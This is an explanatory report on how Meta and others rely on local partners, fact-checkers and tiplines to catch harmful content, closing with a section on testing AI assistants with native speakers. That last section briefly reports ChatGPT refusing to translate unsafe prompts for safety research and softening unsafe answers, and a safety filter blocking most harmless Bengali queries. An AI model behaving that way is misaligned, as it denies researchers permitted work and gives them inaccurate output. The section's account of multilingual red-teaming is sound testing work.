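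Meta decides which organisations to admit as partners. In February 2023 it had 465 partners representing 122 countries, an average of fewer than four per country, and about 70 countries had none. The partners ranged from small groups in war zones to international human rights organisations. They report death threats, incitement, hacked accounts and people impersonating activists, and they also ask Meta to restore posts and accounts that it removed by mistake.

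Staff at Meta's partner organisations have to report through their personal accounts on the platform, and Meta accepts emails only from a few approved addresses at each organisation. When Internews did its research, a new employee who wrote from an unapproved address got no error message, so the report could be lost without either side knowing.

Meta told Internews that software played no part in assessing partners' reports. The reports went to an escalations team that worked around the clock and first reviewed anything that might lead to imminent harm. The team also considered which rule the post might break and whether the country was in crisis or close to an election. If the post was not in English, the team brought in a native speaker. Specialists helped with harmful misinformation, and the staff who write Meta's rules helped with borderline cases. Meta then removed or restored the content,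 or took a broader step such as disabling a hashtag, and told the partner what it had done. It generally expected the process to take one to five days.

Meta gave this description in February 2023, before it began handing much of its other review work to AI. The process it described also depends on Meta having a native speaker to bring in. Where Meta has no staff, the partner may have to provide a translation along with the warning.

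Partners help decide whether some rules have been broken. Meta removes certain false claims only if they could lead to imminent physical harm, and it relies on partners to judge whether a claim is false and whether it is dangerous. A local organisation may be the only one that knows a rumour about a poisoned well is untrue and that people in the area have killed over such rumours before. One partner told Internews that Meta had explained this rule, but that they had never known the company to use it.

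### Waiting for a reply

Internews gathered the experiences of 24 partners, including itself, through interviews, surveys and informal discussions. Almost all of those interviewed had waited more than a month for at least one reply, and more than a third had waited several months. Almost all had also sent reports that received only an automatic acknowledgement. Two had stopped using the channel because of this.

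On 21 June 2022, Internews reported posts to Meta that contained misinformation, hate speech and incitement to violence against LGBT people. Meta replied 232 days later, on 8 February 2023, that the posts did not break its rules. The posts were still online when Internews published its findings.

Another partner, which Meta had chosen for its local knowledge, had reported posts that falsely accused someone of belonging to the Islamic State group, one of them with a doctored photo. The partner warned that the posts were fake and dangerous, but Meta answered that they did not violate its standards. The person was later murdered, though not necessarily because of the posts. Meta took them down after the partner wrote again with a link to a news article about the murder.

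After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, partners in Ukraine usually got an answer within 24 to 72 hours, faster than before the invasion. Partners in Ethiopia regularly waited weeks or months, although the war in Tigray was also producing threats and incitement.

Internews concluded that if Meta could meet these times in Ukraine, it could meet them anywhere. That may be slightly overstated, because people who read Ukrainian are easier to hire than people who read Tigrinya. But Facebook found dozens of Burmese speakers within months once it decided to look, so a shortage of candidates is unlikely to explain a wait of several months.

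The journalist Tekendra Parmar found similar delays in Ethiopia while investigating the program for the news site Insider. According to the summary in the Online Journalism Awards' *Content Moderation*, partners sometimes waited months for a response to posts they had flagged as urgent. One partner repeatedly alerted Meta to threatening posts about Meareg Amare, the chemistry professor, before he was murdered. If his son's account is also right, Meta received warnings through both the priority channel and the ordinary tool, and did not act on either in time.

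### Meta's own figures

Internews asked Meta how often and how quickly it answered its partners, but Meta declined to give numbers. Meta later published some in *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025).

| | Second quarter of 2022 | Second quarter of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Items reported | Over 11,800 | Over 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
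| Items sent to the policy team | Over 40 | Over 600 |

A median of less than a day is compatible with waits of several months, because the median is the time taken by the case in the middle and doesn't depend on how long the slowest cases take. If 60 out of 100 cases took 0.87 days, 21 took three days and 19 took 60 days, the results would match Meta's median and its 81%, but the average wait would be about 12.6 days ((60 × 0.87 + 21 × 3 + 19 × 60) ÷ 100).

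Another difference is that Internews asked partners whether they had *ever* waited more than a month, while Meta counted cases. If only 5% of reports took that long, a partner that sent 60 reports would still have a 95% chance of at least one such wait (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). So we can't infer much about how common long delays were from the finding that almost every partner had experienced one.

One partner Internews interviewed estimated that it was by then getting answers to most of its reports within five days, but that about 20% took weeks or never got one. In Meta's figures for 2024, 19% of cases took longer than five days. Both figures suggest that the channel usually works but fails about one time in five, though one partner's estimate cannot confirm a global figure.

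Meta objected that Internews's small sample did not give a full or accurate picture. The sample covered only about 5% of partners and was not random, since Internews approached organisations it already knew. Unhappy partners may also have been keener to take part. But Internews had asked Meta to tell all its partners about the review, and Meta refused.

Meta's figures count a case as resolved when Meta sends a final response, even if the response is wrong. If Meta had rejected the report about the Islamic State accusation within an hour, the case would have improved both the median and the five-day figure. A case that never gets a final response has no turnaround time, so it may not appear in the median. Meta does not explain how it treats these cases, and it has not published the share of reports that led to action.

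The median for 2022 is also surprisingly low. Half of all cases worldwide took about a day or less, even though Internews presented Ukraine's 24 to 72 hours as exceptionally fast. This may be because a few partners send large numbers of simple reports, such as lists of fake accounts, which staff can close quickly. Hard cases from places like Ethiopia would then make up much of the slower half. Figures by country or by urgency would show whether this is right, but Meta broke its results down only by continent-sized regions, one of which groups Haiti with the United States.

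### A video from Haiti

Meta published these figures because of a video that a Facebook user posted in May 2023. It showed people trying to break into a Haitian police station cell holding a suspected gang member. Someone shouted that they were going to break the lock, and there was a call for a lynching. A Trusted Partner reported the video 11 days after it was posted, and Meta removed it eight days later.

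The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, agreed that the video broke the rule against inciting violence. But it concluded that, because of the delay, Meta should have left the video up as newsworthy. A call to break open a cell is most dangerous in the first few hours. After 19 days, removing the video could do little to protect the prisoner, but people could still learn what had happened by watching it.

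If Meta had answered the partner immediately, the video would still have been online for 11 days. Meta measures response times from when a report arrives, so they exclude the time a partner takes to notice a post, which was the longer part of the delay in this case. Partners have other work and cannot watch everything posted in their country, so harmful posts can go unnoticed for a long time even when the priority channel is fast.

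In December 2023 the Oversight Board recommended that Meta assess how quickly and effectively it responds to partners, especially where its automated tools are weak. Meta published its figures 14 months later. Meta may not face such pressure from the Board for much longer. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta has cut the Board's funding significantly this year and has told members that it may stop funding the Board after 2028.

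### The program in 2025

Meta removed more than 60,000 items in 2025 as a result of the program. If partners had kept reporting at the 2024 rate, they would have sent about 197,000 items, and Meta would have removed about 30% of them. The true share could be quite different, since Meta has not published the number of reports for 2025. Some partners also write to get content restored, so a removal rate of 100% would not be the right target.

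Partners can also influence how Meta treats a whole country. In 2025 the armed group M23 seized territory in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Partners warned Meta that violence was escalating and that the risk of attacks between communities was growing. Meta says these warnings led it to designate the situation as a crisis under its Crisis Policy Protocol, a set of emergency measures. Staff then reviewed the keywords used for detection and consulted partners about which false rumours might get people hurt.

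Meta already knew about the conflict, which a team had been following since late 2021, but the partners showed that it was getting worse. Local organisations may be most useful for this kind of warning. Reporting a post can get that post removed, whereas a crisis designation can change what the software looks for. In Libya, for example, Meta turned automatic detection of hateful conduct back on after it applied the protocol. In a country without partners, Meta's own staff have to notice that such a change is needed.

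Meta does not say when the Congolese alerts arrived or how long it took to act on them. The report also omits the number of partners and their response times, so readers cannot tell whether the channel has become faster or slower since 2024.

### Trusted flaggers under EU law

YouTube's Priority Flagger program and TikTok's Community Partner Channel resemble Meta's program. Each company picks the organisations, gives them a separate way to report and reads their reports sooner, but it can later choose to ignore them. YouTube admits government agencies as well as non-profits.

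Under Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators, rather than companies, decide who qualifies as a trusted flagger. An organisation applies to the regulator in the member state where it is based and must show that it is expert in finding illegal content, independent of the platforms, and careful and accurate in its reports. All but the smallest platforms must then give its reports priority and decide on them "without undue delay". The platform still decides whether to remove the content, and a flagger that sends too many bad reports can lose its status.

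| | Meta's Trusted Partner program | Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Who admits organisations | Meta | National regulators |
| What they report | Breaches of Meta's rules, mistaken removals, account problems | Illegal content |
| Time limit | None; Meta expected 1 to 5 days | None; "without undue delay" |
| Public list of members | No | Yes |
| Size | 465 organisations, 122 countries (February 2023) | 90 organisations, 22 countries (November 2026) |

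The figures for Article 22 come from *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026). The flaggers include child protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers, consumer organisations and private anti-piracy firms.

The EU system is more transparent than Meta's. Each trusted flagger has to publish a yearly report on the notices it sent and what the platforms did about them. Platforms have to publish how many notices they received from trusted flaggers, and the median time they took to act on notices in general. Meta gave Internews no equivalent information about its program.

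However, the law does little for small languages. Five of the 27 member states had no trusted flagger in November, and regulators certify organisations for their knowledge of a type of content, not of a language. Telecompaper's *Irish regulator awards Trusted Flagger status to three groups* lists a typical selection: a Jewish community council, a music rights organisation and an internet hotline, each certified for three years. The Central Bank of Ireland already had the status. None of these organisations is an obvious place to report a threat written in Romani.

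An organisation in Addis Ababa cannot apply for trusted flagger status under EU law, because it has no base in the EU. A group of Ethiopian exiles in Frankfurt could, and might then flag an Amharic post that breaks German law on incitement. The platform could comply by hiding the post in Europe and leaving it visible in Ethiopia. Meta says it first checks every such report against its own rules and removes violations everywhere, so the exiles might get the post taken down worldwide. But this would require a reviewer who understands Amharic, which EU law does not guarantee.

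### AI assistants

No maker of a major AI assistant appears to run a program like Meta's. OpenAI and Anthropic accept tips from outsiders, but neither seems to have a standing program in which it admits local organisations, prioritises their reports and commits to replying.

EU law probably does not require AI deployers to give priority to trusted flaggers' reports about private chats. Article 22 of the Digital Services Act covers *online platforms*, which store information for their users and spread it to the public. A private conversation with ChatGPT is not spread to the public, so a trusted flagger has no clear right to priority when reporting one. Features that let users publish something, such as a custom chatbot, come closer to meeting the definition.

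ChatGPT can also search the web, but Article 22 does not apply to search engines, which the law puts in a separate category. The largest search engines have to assess and reduce the risks they create, and the law lists cooperation with trusted flaggers as one possible measure. Even if Article 22 covered every part of ChatGPT, it might not help with an answer that gives the wrong dose of fever syrup, because trusted flaggers deal with illegal content and such an answer may not be illegal.

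Outsiders cannot read people's conversations with an assistant, so a priority channel for reports about assistants would probably need different partners from those that social media companies use. People who see the effects of bad medical advice, such as the nurse in the invented case, are best placed to notice it. She can ask the assistant the mother's question in the same language and send the company the answer. If she worked for an organisation whose emails the company read within a day, a doctor who knew the language could check the dose that week.

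Such a nurse might see two or three cases a year, hardly enough to justify training her to use a special channel. A national poison centre or a nurses' association could instead collect reports from many clinics and pass on the ones that fit a pattern.

### The costs of relying on partners

Meta does not pay its partners. They report what they find and pass on reports from journalists, aid workers and other groups that have no access to the company. If each of the 49,200 items reported in the second quarter of 2024 took half an hour to find and describe, the work would have occupied about 50 full-time employees. Some of the work is also distressing. One partner told Internews that Meta had asked for more details a month after a report, so its staff had to go through every hateful link again.

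Payment carries risks. A group that depends on Meta's money may be slower to criticise the company in public, and a hostile government could call it a foreign company's paid agent. An independent fund would reduce the first risk but not the second. The partners Internews spoke to mainly wanted a properly staffed program that answered them, and the lack of an answer had discouraged several of them more than the lack of money.

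When partners depend on grants, a funding decision in another country can shut down part of a company's detection system, even though no one at the company chose to. Internews, for example, relied heavily on American foreign aid, much of it from USAID. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the State Department absorbed what was left of USAID in July 2025.

Reporting can also put partners in danger, since the people they report may include soldiers, officials or members of armed groups. Some partners told Internews they worried about who at Meta could see their names. Meta's policy staff sometimes deal with governments whose supporters the partners are reporting. Meta keeps its list of partners secret to protect them, but this makes it hard for partners to find one another and compare experiences, or for outsiders to check whether a country has any partners.

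Partners in democracies can face retaliation too. WikiLeaks falsely accused Internews of backing online censorship, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Supporters of the Trump administration then attacked the organisation, and someone published its leaders' private details online.

Governments may want to become flaggers themselves. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should monitor public posts and seek trusted-flagger status. Jahangir reports that the Commission argues smugglers use social media to organise illegal crossings. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and 27 other organisations want the Commission to withdraw the plan because they see it as a threat to free speech (Gullo (2026), in *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat*). The limits of the trusted-flagger scheme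 as a whole are still under discussion, and in July the Foundation commented on the Commission's draft guidelines for trusted flaggers (York (2026), in *EFF and ARTICLE 19 Submission to the European Commission*).

A flagger cannot order a removal, and some public bodies know things that nobody else does. A central bank, for example, is well placed to judge whether an investment firm is real. But a platform has to decide whether a government's report is honest, and it may have no way to tell in a country where it has no staff. Facebook took this risk when it gave Myanmar's government a direct line to the company. Europeans can at least challenge Frontex in court and read about it in the press. Where people can do neither, a company would be safer giving priority to several independent groups that can contradict one another.

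Many partners avoid the official channel when they can. Outside Ukraine, those with the best experiences usually wrote directly to someone they knew at Meta, over WhatsApp or Signal. Internews staff took up one urgent report by email after it had gone unanswered for 12 days, and it took 40 days in total to resolve. Another partner got much faster and better decisions after Meta replaced its contact for the country, who was from outside the country and did not understand the issues, with someone who understood them and replied even late at night.

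These relationships work because a contact who has dealt with a partner for years can tell which of its urgent reports need action that day, and can ask a question without starting a new case. But small or new organisations don't have such contacts, and organisations that do can lose them suddenly. When Meta was cutting jobs before Internews published its findings, one partner considered writing to Mark Zuckerberg to ask him not to fire their contact.

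## Local organisations that watch for harm

Most groups in Meta's Trusted Partner program report posts they come across while doing other work. Other local organisations look for harmful content as their main job. They check popular rumours, answer questions from the public, examine possible fakes or record the insults people use online.

Most local organisations that watch for harm are fact-checkers. In *2026 census*, written for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre at Duke University, Ryan (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries. The projects work in 70 languages, which is about 1% of the world's languages but probably includes most of the largest by number of speakers.

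### Fact-checking partners

Meta launched a program in 2016 that pays fact-checkers to review posts on its platforms. Nearly 160 fact-checking projects were taking part in early 2025, about a third of all those active worldwide, according to Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census*. Partners need certification from either the International Fact-Checking Network, which is part of an American journalism non-profit called the Poynter Institute, or a similar European network.

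A partner finds a suspicious post, investigates the claim and publishes an article that shows its sources. It then rates the post as false, partly false, altered or missing context, the categories Meta lists in its report under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation. The partner cannot remove posts. Meta's staff decide what to do, usually adding a warning label and, for false posts, reducing their distribution. Meta's software then looks for copies of the claim and labels those too.

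A small team can have a large effect because the software labels copies. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) reports that Meta put fact-checking labels on 49.3 million items in the EU in 2025. Mündges coordinates a network of European fact-checkers. This kind of matching would suit a country like Myanmar, where users copied and pasted rumours and the copies remained after the original was gone. But the software has to recognise reworded rumours, which is probably harder in Burmese than in French.

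There is some evidence that the ratings reduce harm. In a working paper led by researchers at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, one author spent 18 months as a fact-checker at the news agency AFP and recorded data on 944 false stories. The team compared stories AFP had checked with similar ones it had not, and found that a check can reduce a story's later reach on Facebook, according to the news site Indicator. Users' own choices, rather than Meta's ranking, may explain some of the reduction. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, because AFP skipped some stories when it could not find definitive evidence.

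Partners also find large operations that Meta has let through. Members of the European network have repeatedly exposed groups of hundreds of pages that automatically post made-up stories about politicians and celebrities.

Two of Meta's policies limit which posts its partners rate. Meta exempted politicians and candidates from fact-checking, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's *An open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the world's fact-checkers* (2025). It also discourages partners from labelling posts by publishers outside their country, Mündges writes. A partner may therefore understand that a rumour is dangerous but be unable to rate the post if it comes from a minister or from an exile with a popular page abroad.

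### Tiplines on messaging apps

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, so the company's classifiers and fact-checkers can't see a rumour there unless someone passes it on. A *tipline* is a number or account where the public can send suspicious messages to be checked.

When a user forwards a message to a tipline, software compares it with claims the organisation has already checked. If one matches, the user gets an answer immediately. Otherwise a fact-checker decides whether the claim can be checked and, if so, investigates it and sends the user the result. Since 2018, the non-profit Meedan has provided software and other support to most of Meta's fact-checking partners that run WhatsApp tiplines, according to Meedan's *Meta divests from information integrity*.

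*Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) examines a tipline that ran during India's 2019 general election. The tipline received about 34,700 different images and 37,800 different texts, which the researchers compared with messages from large public WhatsApp groups. Of the images shared at least 100 times in those groups, 67% had also reached the tipline, as had 23% of the texts shared that often. Articles by Indian fact-checkers from the same period matched only 10% of these popular texts. Three of the study's five authors were affiliated with Meedan, so they had some interest in a good result.

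The tipline also received about 80% of the most popular tenth of images before they appeared in the public groups. But only 39% of image shares and 32% of text shares in the groups came after someone had sent the item to the tipline. Even if fact-checkers had judged every item instantly and their verdicts had stopped all further sharing, most of the sharing in the groups would already have happened.

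The largest cluster of election messages gave false advice to voters whose names were missing from the electoral roll, telling them to show an identity card and demand a "challenge vote". WhatsApp could not have found these messages by scanning, but people sent them to the tipline 2,121 times, in five languages.

Six Indian fact-checking organisations ran tiplines for the 2021 state elections. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) analysed 580 text messages sent to the tiplines.

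| Language | Messages | Average days until a check appeared | Share with no verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 271 | 2.15 | 64% |
| Hindi | 199 | 2.98 | 74% |
| Telugu | 110 | 3.2 | 57% |

Telugu speakers waited about a day longer than English speakers. Two-thirds of all the messages got no verdict, because they were out of scope, too vague or impossible to confirm. Many had no claim to check, such as one asking for the capital of India. But one user wrote, in Hindi typed with Latin letters, that the matter was serious and asked for someone to talk to them. The checkers marked this message out of scope. They marked another, which complained of a hospital's negligence, inconclusive. Both decisions were reasonable for an organisation that checks rumours, but India was then in its deadliest wave of COVID-19, and both messages may have reported real harm.

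The sample also leaves out the main languages of the places that held the elections. Most people in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry speak Assamese, Malayalam, Tamil or Bengali, and none of these languages had the 100 checked messages needed for the study. The organisations may have had few readers there, but a company that relied on these tiplines would have heard little from the people who were voting.

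Local organisations can also receive more messages than they can check individually. *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election* (2024) reports that three fact-checking organisations received 49,422 submissions in 76 days, or about 650 a day. Another 223,621 came through a WhatsApp chatbot run by Brazil's election authority. By comparison, *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that BOOM, an Indian fact-checker, published 1,067 checks in 2025, about three a day. A busy tipline therefore has to answer most people by matching their messages with earlier checks, and a new rumour in a small language will have no earlier check.

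A tipline's findings go mainly to the people who asked and to the fact-checker's readers. If the organisation is also a Meta partner, it can rate the same rumour when it appears on Facebook. Kazemi and colleagues suggest using the findings on WhatsApp too. Fact-checkers would supply digital fingerprints of false images, and each user's phone would check incoming images against them, without WhatsApp seeing any messages. The researchers estimate that matching images and texts on the phone could identify up to 40% of the misinformation shared in public groups.

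People could also send a tipline screenshots of an AI assistant's answers, though probably only when they already had doubts.

### Suspected deepfakes

Fact-checkers can often test a rumour by phoning the people involved. A recording in which a candidate seems to admit to fraud is harder to check, because the candidate will deny it whether or not it is real.

An industry group called the Misinformation Combat Alliance set up India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which worked with Meta to open a WhatsApp tipline on 25 March 2024, shortly before a general election. Anyone can send in audio or video, and the unit assesses whether AI produced any of it. The tipline covers English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, according to Eastern Mirror's *MCA, Meta partner to launch WhatsApp tipline to detect deepfakes in India* (2024). A later press release, in TimesTech's *MCA's WhatsApp tipline has emerged as trusted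 resource to combat AI-generated misinformation*, says the tipline had received "hundreds of messages".

That is very few for a country with more than 400 million WhatsApp users, but there may not have been many deepfakes to send. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2024) reports that AI had generated only 2% of the content checked by a large coalition of Indian fact-checkers and publishers during the election. The share has probably grown since then. AI-generated fakes made up 20% of BOOM's checks in 2025, twice the 2024 share.

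Deepfake detectors often work badly on the recordings these analysts receive. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 801*, which rests on a 2024 report in WIRED, describes tools whose training data makes them favour Western faces and English speech, so they are less accurate on content from elsewhere. Messaging apps cause further errors by compressing video and audio files, which can erase the faint traces of editing that detectors rely on or add marks that resemble them.

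Analysts can get around some of these problems without better software. They can ask the sender where the file came from and look for an earlier copy that fewer people have forwarded. They can also run several detectors, since one may work where another fails. Someone who speaks the candidate's dialect may notice the wrong accent. The best evidence is often the original footage, because an analyst who finds the real speech that someone altered has little need for a detector.

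Local groups can also ask for outside help. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, runs a rapid response force that passes suspicious files from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic experts. In 2023 it had experts examine two recordings in which an Indian state minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan, seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption. The minister said they were fake, but the experts judged at least one to be genuine. A platform that took down the recordings because of his denial would have removed evidence.

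### Lists of slurs and coded terms

Some groups keep lists of the words people use to attack a community. A useful entry gives the word's literal meaning, target, common spellings and harmless uses. A company can use the list to find posts for review, train a classifier or brief its reviewers.

PeaceTech Lab, a non-profit in Washington, published a list of hateful terms used in South Sudan in 2016, during the country's civil war. One entry was MTN, a phone company whose slogan was "everywhere you go". Some people used the name as an insult for the Dinka, the largest ethnic group, to suggest that they were everywhere. A translation tool would not reveal this meaning. But a company that blocked every post containing "MTN" would mostly have removed harmless posts about phone service.

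In 2017, Facebook started removing posts in Myanmar that contained the anti-Muslim slur "kalar". The Burmese word for chickpea begins with the same letters, and users complained that Facebook was removing harmless posts. A list of words can help reviewers find posts to check, but a person or a capable model still has to read them.

Slur lists go out of date quickly. Kenyans had replaced *madoadoa* with *sipangwi* by the 2022 election, so a company using a list from the earlier violence would have searched for the wrong word. A published list also shows abusive users which words to avoid, so a group that sends the company new terms every week during an election is more useful than a long list. In its human rights report for 2024, Meta calls its partners' work on blasphemy accusations and hostile language in Pakistan a success story. A mob there may kill someone accused of blasphemy, so learning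 a new term a few days late could matter a great deal.

### Meta's retreat from fact-checking

In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking program in the United States, saying that fact-checkers had been too politically biased. The decision affected ten American partners, while Meta kept similar arrangements in about 119 countries, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Meta replaced the American program with Community Notes, in which volunteers write short corrections to posts. A note appears only if users who normally disagree rate it as helpful.

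Meta says Community Notes now appear on twice as many American posts a day as fact-checks used to. But the volunteers who write them seem to choose different posts from the fact-checkers. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025. The figure for X, which has run its own version for longer, was 20.5%. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about a children's vaccine and about voter fraud in New York.

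Notes also don't carry over to copies of a post. Meta's volunteers wrote about 50,000 published notes in roughly 17 months, or about 100 a day, while Meta's software applied about 135,000 fact-checking labels a day in the EU. Meta's claim that notes have doubled the old volume presumably excludes the labels on copies.

Indicator reports that Meta renewed many of its contracts with fact-checkers outside the United States to the end of 2026, often for significantly less money. Meta has not announced a general end to the program abroad, but it plans to expand Community Notes worldwide. In September 2026 it began testing them in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The public can't see the notes yet, and fact-checking continues. Meta says that if the test goes well, it will consider publishing the notes and "transitioning" the fact-checking program, according to Engadget's *Meta is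 testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026).

The Oversight Board urged Meta not to treat Community Notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, according to Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The Board had earlier advised against introducing them in countries with deep polarisation, long conflicts or organised disinformation. The International Fact-Checking Network says the test includes such countries, among them Nicaragua and Venezuela. The network's members, unlike the Board, would lose income if Meta dropped them. Mündges points out that Meta has not said what result would persuade it to keep fact-checkers in any of the 16 countries.

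At the same time, the end of USAID reduced spending on media in Africa, Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries. Of those that answered, 45% said their revenue fell in 2025, 38% cut staff, and only 23% described their finances as sustainable. The survey covers organisations that are still operating, so it probably understates the damage. Ryan counted more than 30 fact-checking projects that stopped publishing in 2025 and ten that started, though the worldwide total fell by 4% in the year to June 2026.

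Both cuts affected the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center. Meta had been its main source of income, and its founder also led a journalism centre that depended heavily on USAID. *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026) reports that the fact-checking centre survived by working with government bodies and private companies, including a successful project with the police on scams.

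### What keeps a partnership going

Many of these organisations are too small to survive a sudden loss of income. In the network's survey, 62% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38% of those that answered a question about Meta's program got more than half their revenue from it. Dubawa, a Nigerian fact-checker and a Meta partner since 2019, said in the Press Council of South Africa's *Meta's fact-checking partners undaunted* that it would have to cut staff if Meta left as abruptly as it did in the United States. A year's notice would give a partner time to find other money. But when XYZ asked about two Polish partners for *Meta's fact-checking U-turn*, Meta would not say how long their agreements would last or whether it planned to extend them.

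A partnership needs more than pay to work. Internews's interviews with Trusted Partners suggested that a contact who knows the country can matter as much as the official channel, and the same is probably true for fact-checkers. Partners also need to know what happened to their work. The International Fact-Checking Network says Meta gave only limited information about the program's results, despite repeated requests. A team that can check three claims a day would choose claims better if it knew which of its ratings had been applied to the most copies, and Meta could easily share this information.

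The work can also be dangerous. In the survey, 65% of organisations reported harassment or threats in 2025, 29% reported pressure or interference from a government, and 20% faced legal action over their journalism. Rosie Pioth, who founded a fact-checking site in the Republic of Congo, fled the country without her family after receiving threats over an investigation into a 1982 airport bombing. A company cannot prevent this, but it can avoid making it worse. People have often blamed fact-checkers for Meta's decisions, so Meta could tell users that its staff, not the fact-checker, decided to restrict a post. It could also pay for lawyers and emergency travel, perhaps through a fund that partners can use without asking Meta first.

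### Paid by the company they watch

A fact-checker that earns half its income from Meta has a reason to avoid criticising the company and to spend its time on the work Meta pays for. If Meta's program covers rumours on Facebook but not speeches by ministers, a small team may check only the rumours, without anyone telling it to.

Partners do criticise Meta in public. In January 2025 more than 100 organisations signed the network's open letter calling Zuckerberg's accusation of bias false. The Mongolian centre signed even though Meta was its main source of income. AFP, another paid partner, has objected to Meta's plans for Latin America, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). However, these organisations were defending a program that paid them. Regularly publishing the cases in which Meta had ignored their findings would be stronger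 evidence of independence.

The network's certification bars partners from party ties and policy advocacy, and assessors review each organisation every year, but neither measure makes a partner less dependent on a single company. Having several funders would reduce that dependence, but only 11% of surveyed organisations get less than a quarter of their income from their largest source. An independent fund would also help if it awarded grants for several years at a time, so that a critical report would not put next year's salaries at risk. The network already distributes grants in a similar way, although Google and YouTube provided the money to start its main fund.

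A fact-checker that replaces Meta's funding with a government's may come to fear offending the government instead of Meta. The Mongolian centre's founder says it protected its editorial independence while working with the police, but that is easier when checking scams than it would be when checking a viral video of officers beating a protester.

### Whose side a partner is on

Even an independent group rarely represents a whole country, because its staff and the people who contact it come from particular regions and communities. In the Indian tipline study, none of the 451 users had sent checked claims to more than one organisation, and Shahi and Hale inferred that each organisation had its own audience. This is weak evidence, since users have little reason to ask the same question twice. Still, a company with one partner probably hears mostly from that partner's audience.

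Relying on a single local partner can be dangerous in a conflict. If that partner belongs to the majority, it may quickly report a minority leader's threats but treat similar threats from its own side as ordinary politics. The company will receive a steady flow of accurate reports and, with no staff in the country, will have no way to tell that they leave out the majority's threats.

Good fact-checkers publish their evidence, so people on any side can check their reasoning. This works well for deciding whether a particular claim is true, but it doesn't help with claims a partner never chose to check.

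Community Notes offers another answer, since a note needs support from people who usually disagree, but this also lets either side block a note. On X, only about 10% of proposed notes are published. Those notes take 14 days on average to appear, according to a submission to the Oversight Board by LatamChequea (2025), a network of Latin American fact-checkers that opposes the change. The method also depends on both sides being online and free to take part. In Myanmar in 2017, a note defending the Rohingya would have needed approval from users who had spent years reading that the Rohingya were invaders, while many Rohingya were fleeing their homes.

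The best option is probably to work with several groups from different communities and compare their reports. If one group sends 50 urgent warnings in a week and another sends none, the company should find out why. Sometimes the partners will contradict each other, and a company without anyone who knows the country will struggle to decide between them. When they disagree about possible violence, the company can limit the spread of the disputed posts for a day or two while someone checks, which does much less damage than a wrong removal or a missed threat.

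## Testing AI systems with people who speak the language

A company can also look for dangerous answers before users receive them. In the hypothetical dosing case, a nurse who speaks the regional language could have asked the assistant about fever syrup before the assistant was released and noticed that the dose was wrong, without a child first falling ill or anyone having to translate a complaint. Someone at the company would still have to read the nurse's finding and correct the answer.

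Testers mainly use red-teaming and benchmarks. In *red-teaming*, they probe a system for harmful behaviour, often without a script. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of prompts with rules for scoring the answers, which lets a company compare models or languages. Both methods require people who know the language, so a company has to hire them for any market where it has no staff.

### Building a local test

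Local doctors, teachers and election workers can say which questions people are likely to ask and which mistakes would be dangerous. A standard list of harms will miss some of these. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, includes seven categories that two widely used lists lack, among them regional separatism and supernatural beliefs (Mustafa and Wu, 2026, *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*). In tests with IndoSafety, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian or Javanese, so choosing a language for testing also means choosing a dialect.

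Native speakers should then write the prompts themselves, because translation can miss the phrases people normally use. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports an example from Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation. In some African languages, the usual way to say that a pregnant woman's waters have broken literally means "thrown away water". A translator working from English may choose a textbook phrase that the model handles correctly, so the model passes the test but fails when a real patient uses the usual phrase.

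Machine translation is even riskier. Mustafa and Wu describe one project in which 71% of machine translations into Bengali contained errors. The researchers cut this to 12% by having a language model rewrite the translations and people correct them. In another project, ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe prompts and sometimes softened unsafe answers.

At least two native speakers should grade each answer separately, with a third person to settle disagreements. The graders should record whether the assistant understood the question and whether its answer was harmful. Asking the same questions in English helps show whether the language is the problem. If the assistant gets a dose wrong in English too, better training in the regional language will not fix the error.

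The test also needs harmless questions, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful ones. In a study that Mustafa and Wu review, a safety filter that blocks statistically unusual text stopped 87% of harmless Bengali queries.

Testers should repeat all this after each update. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) summarises experiments in which correcting a model's facts in English often failed to correct them in Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. A company that fixed the syrup dose in English could easily believe it had fixed the dose in every language.

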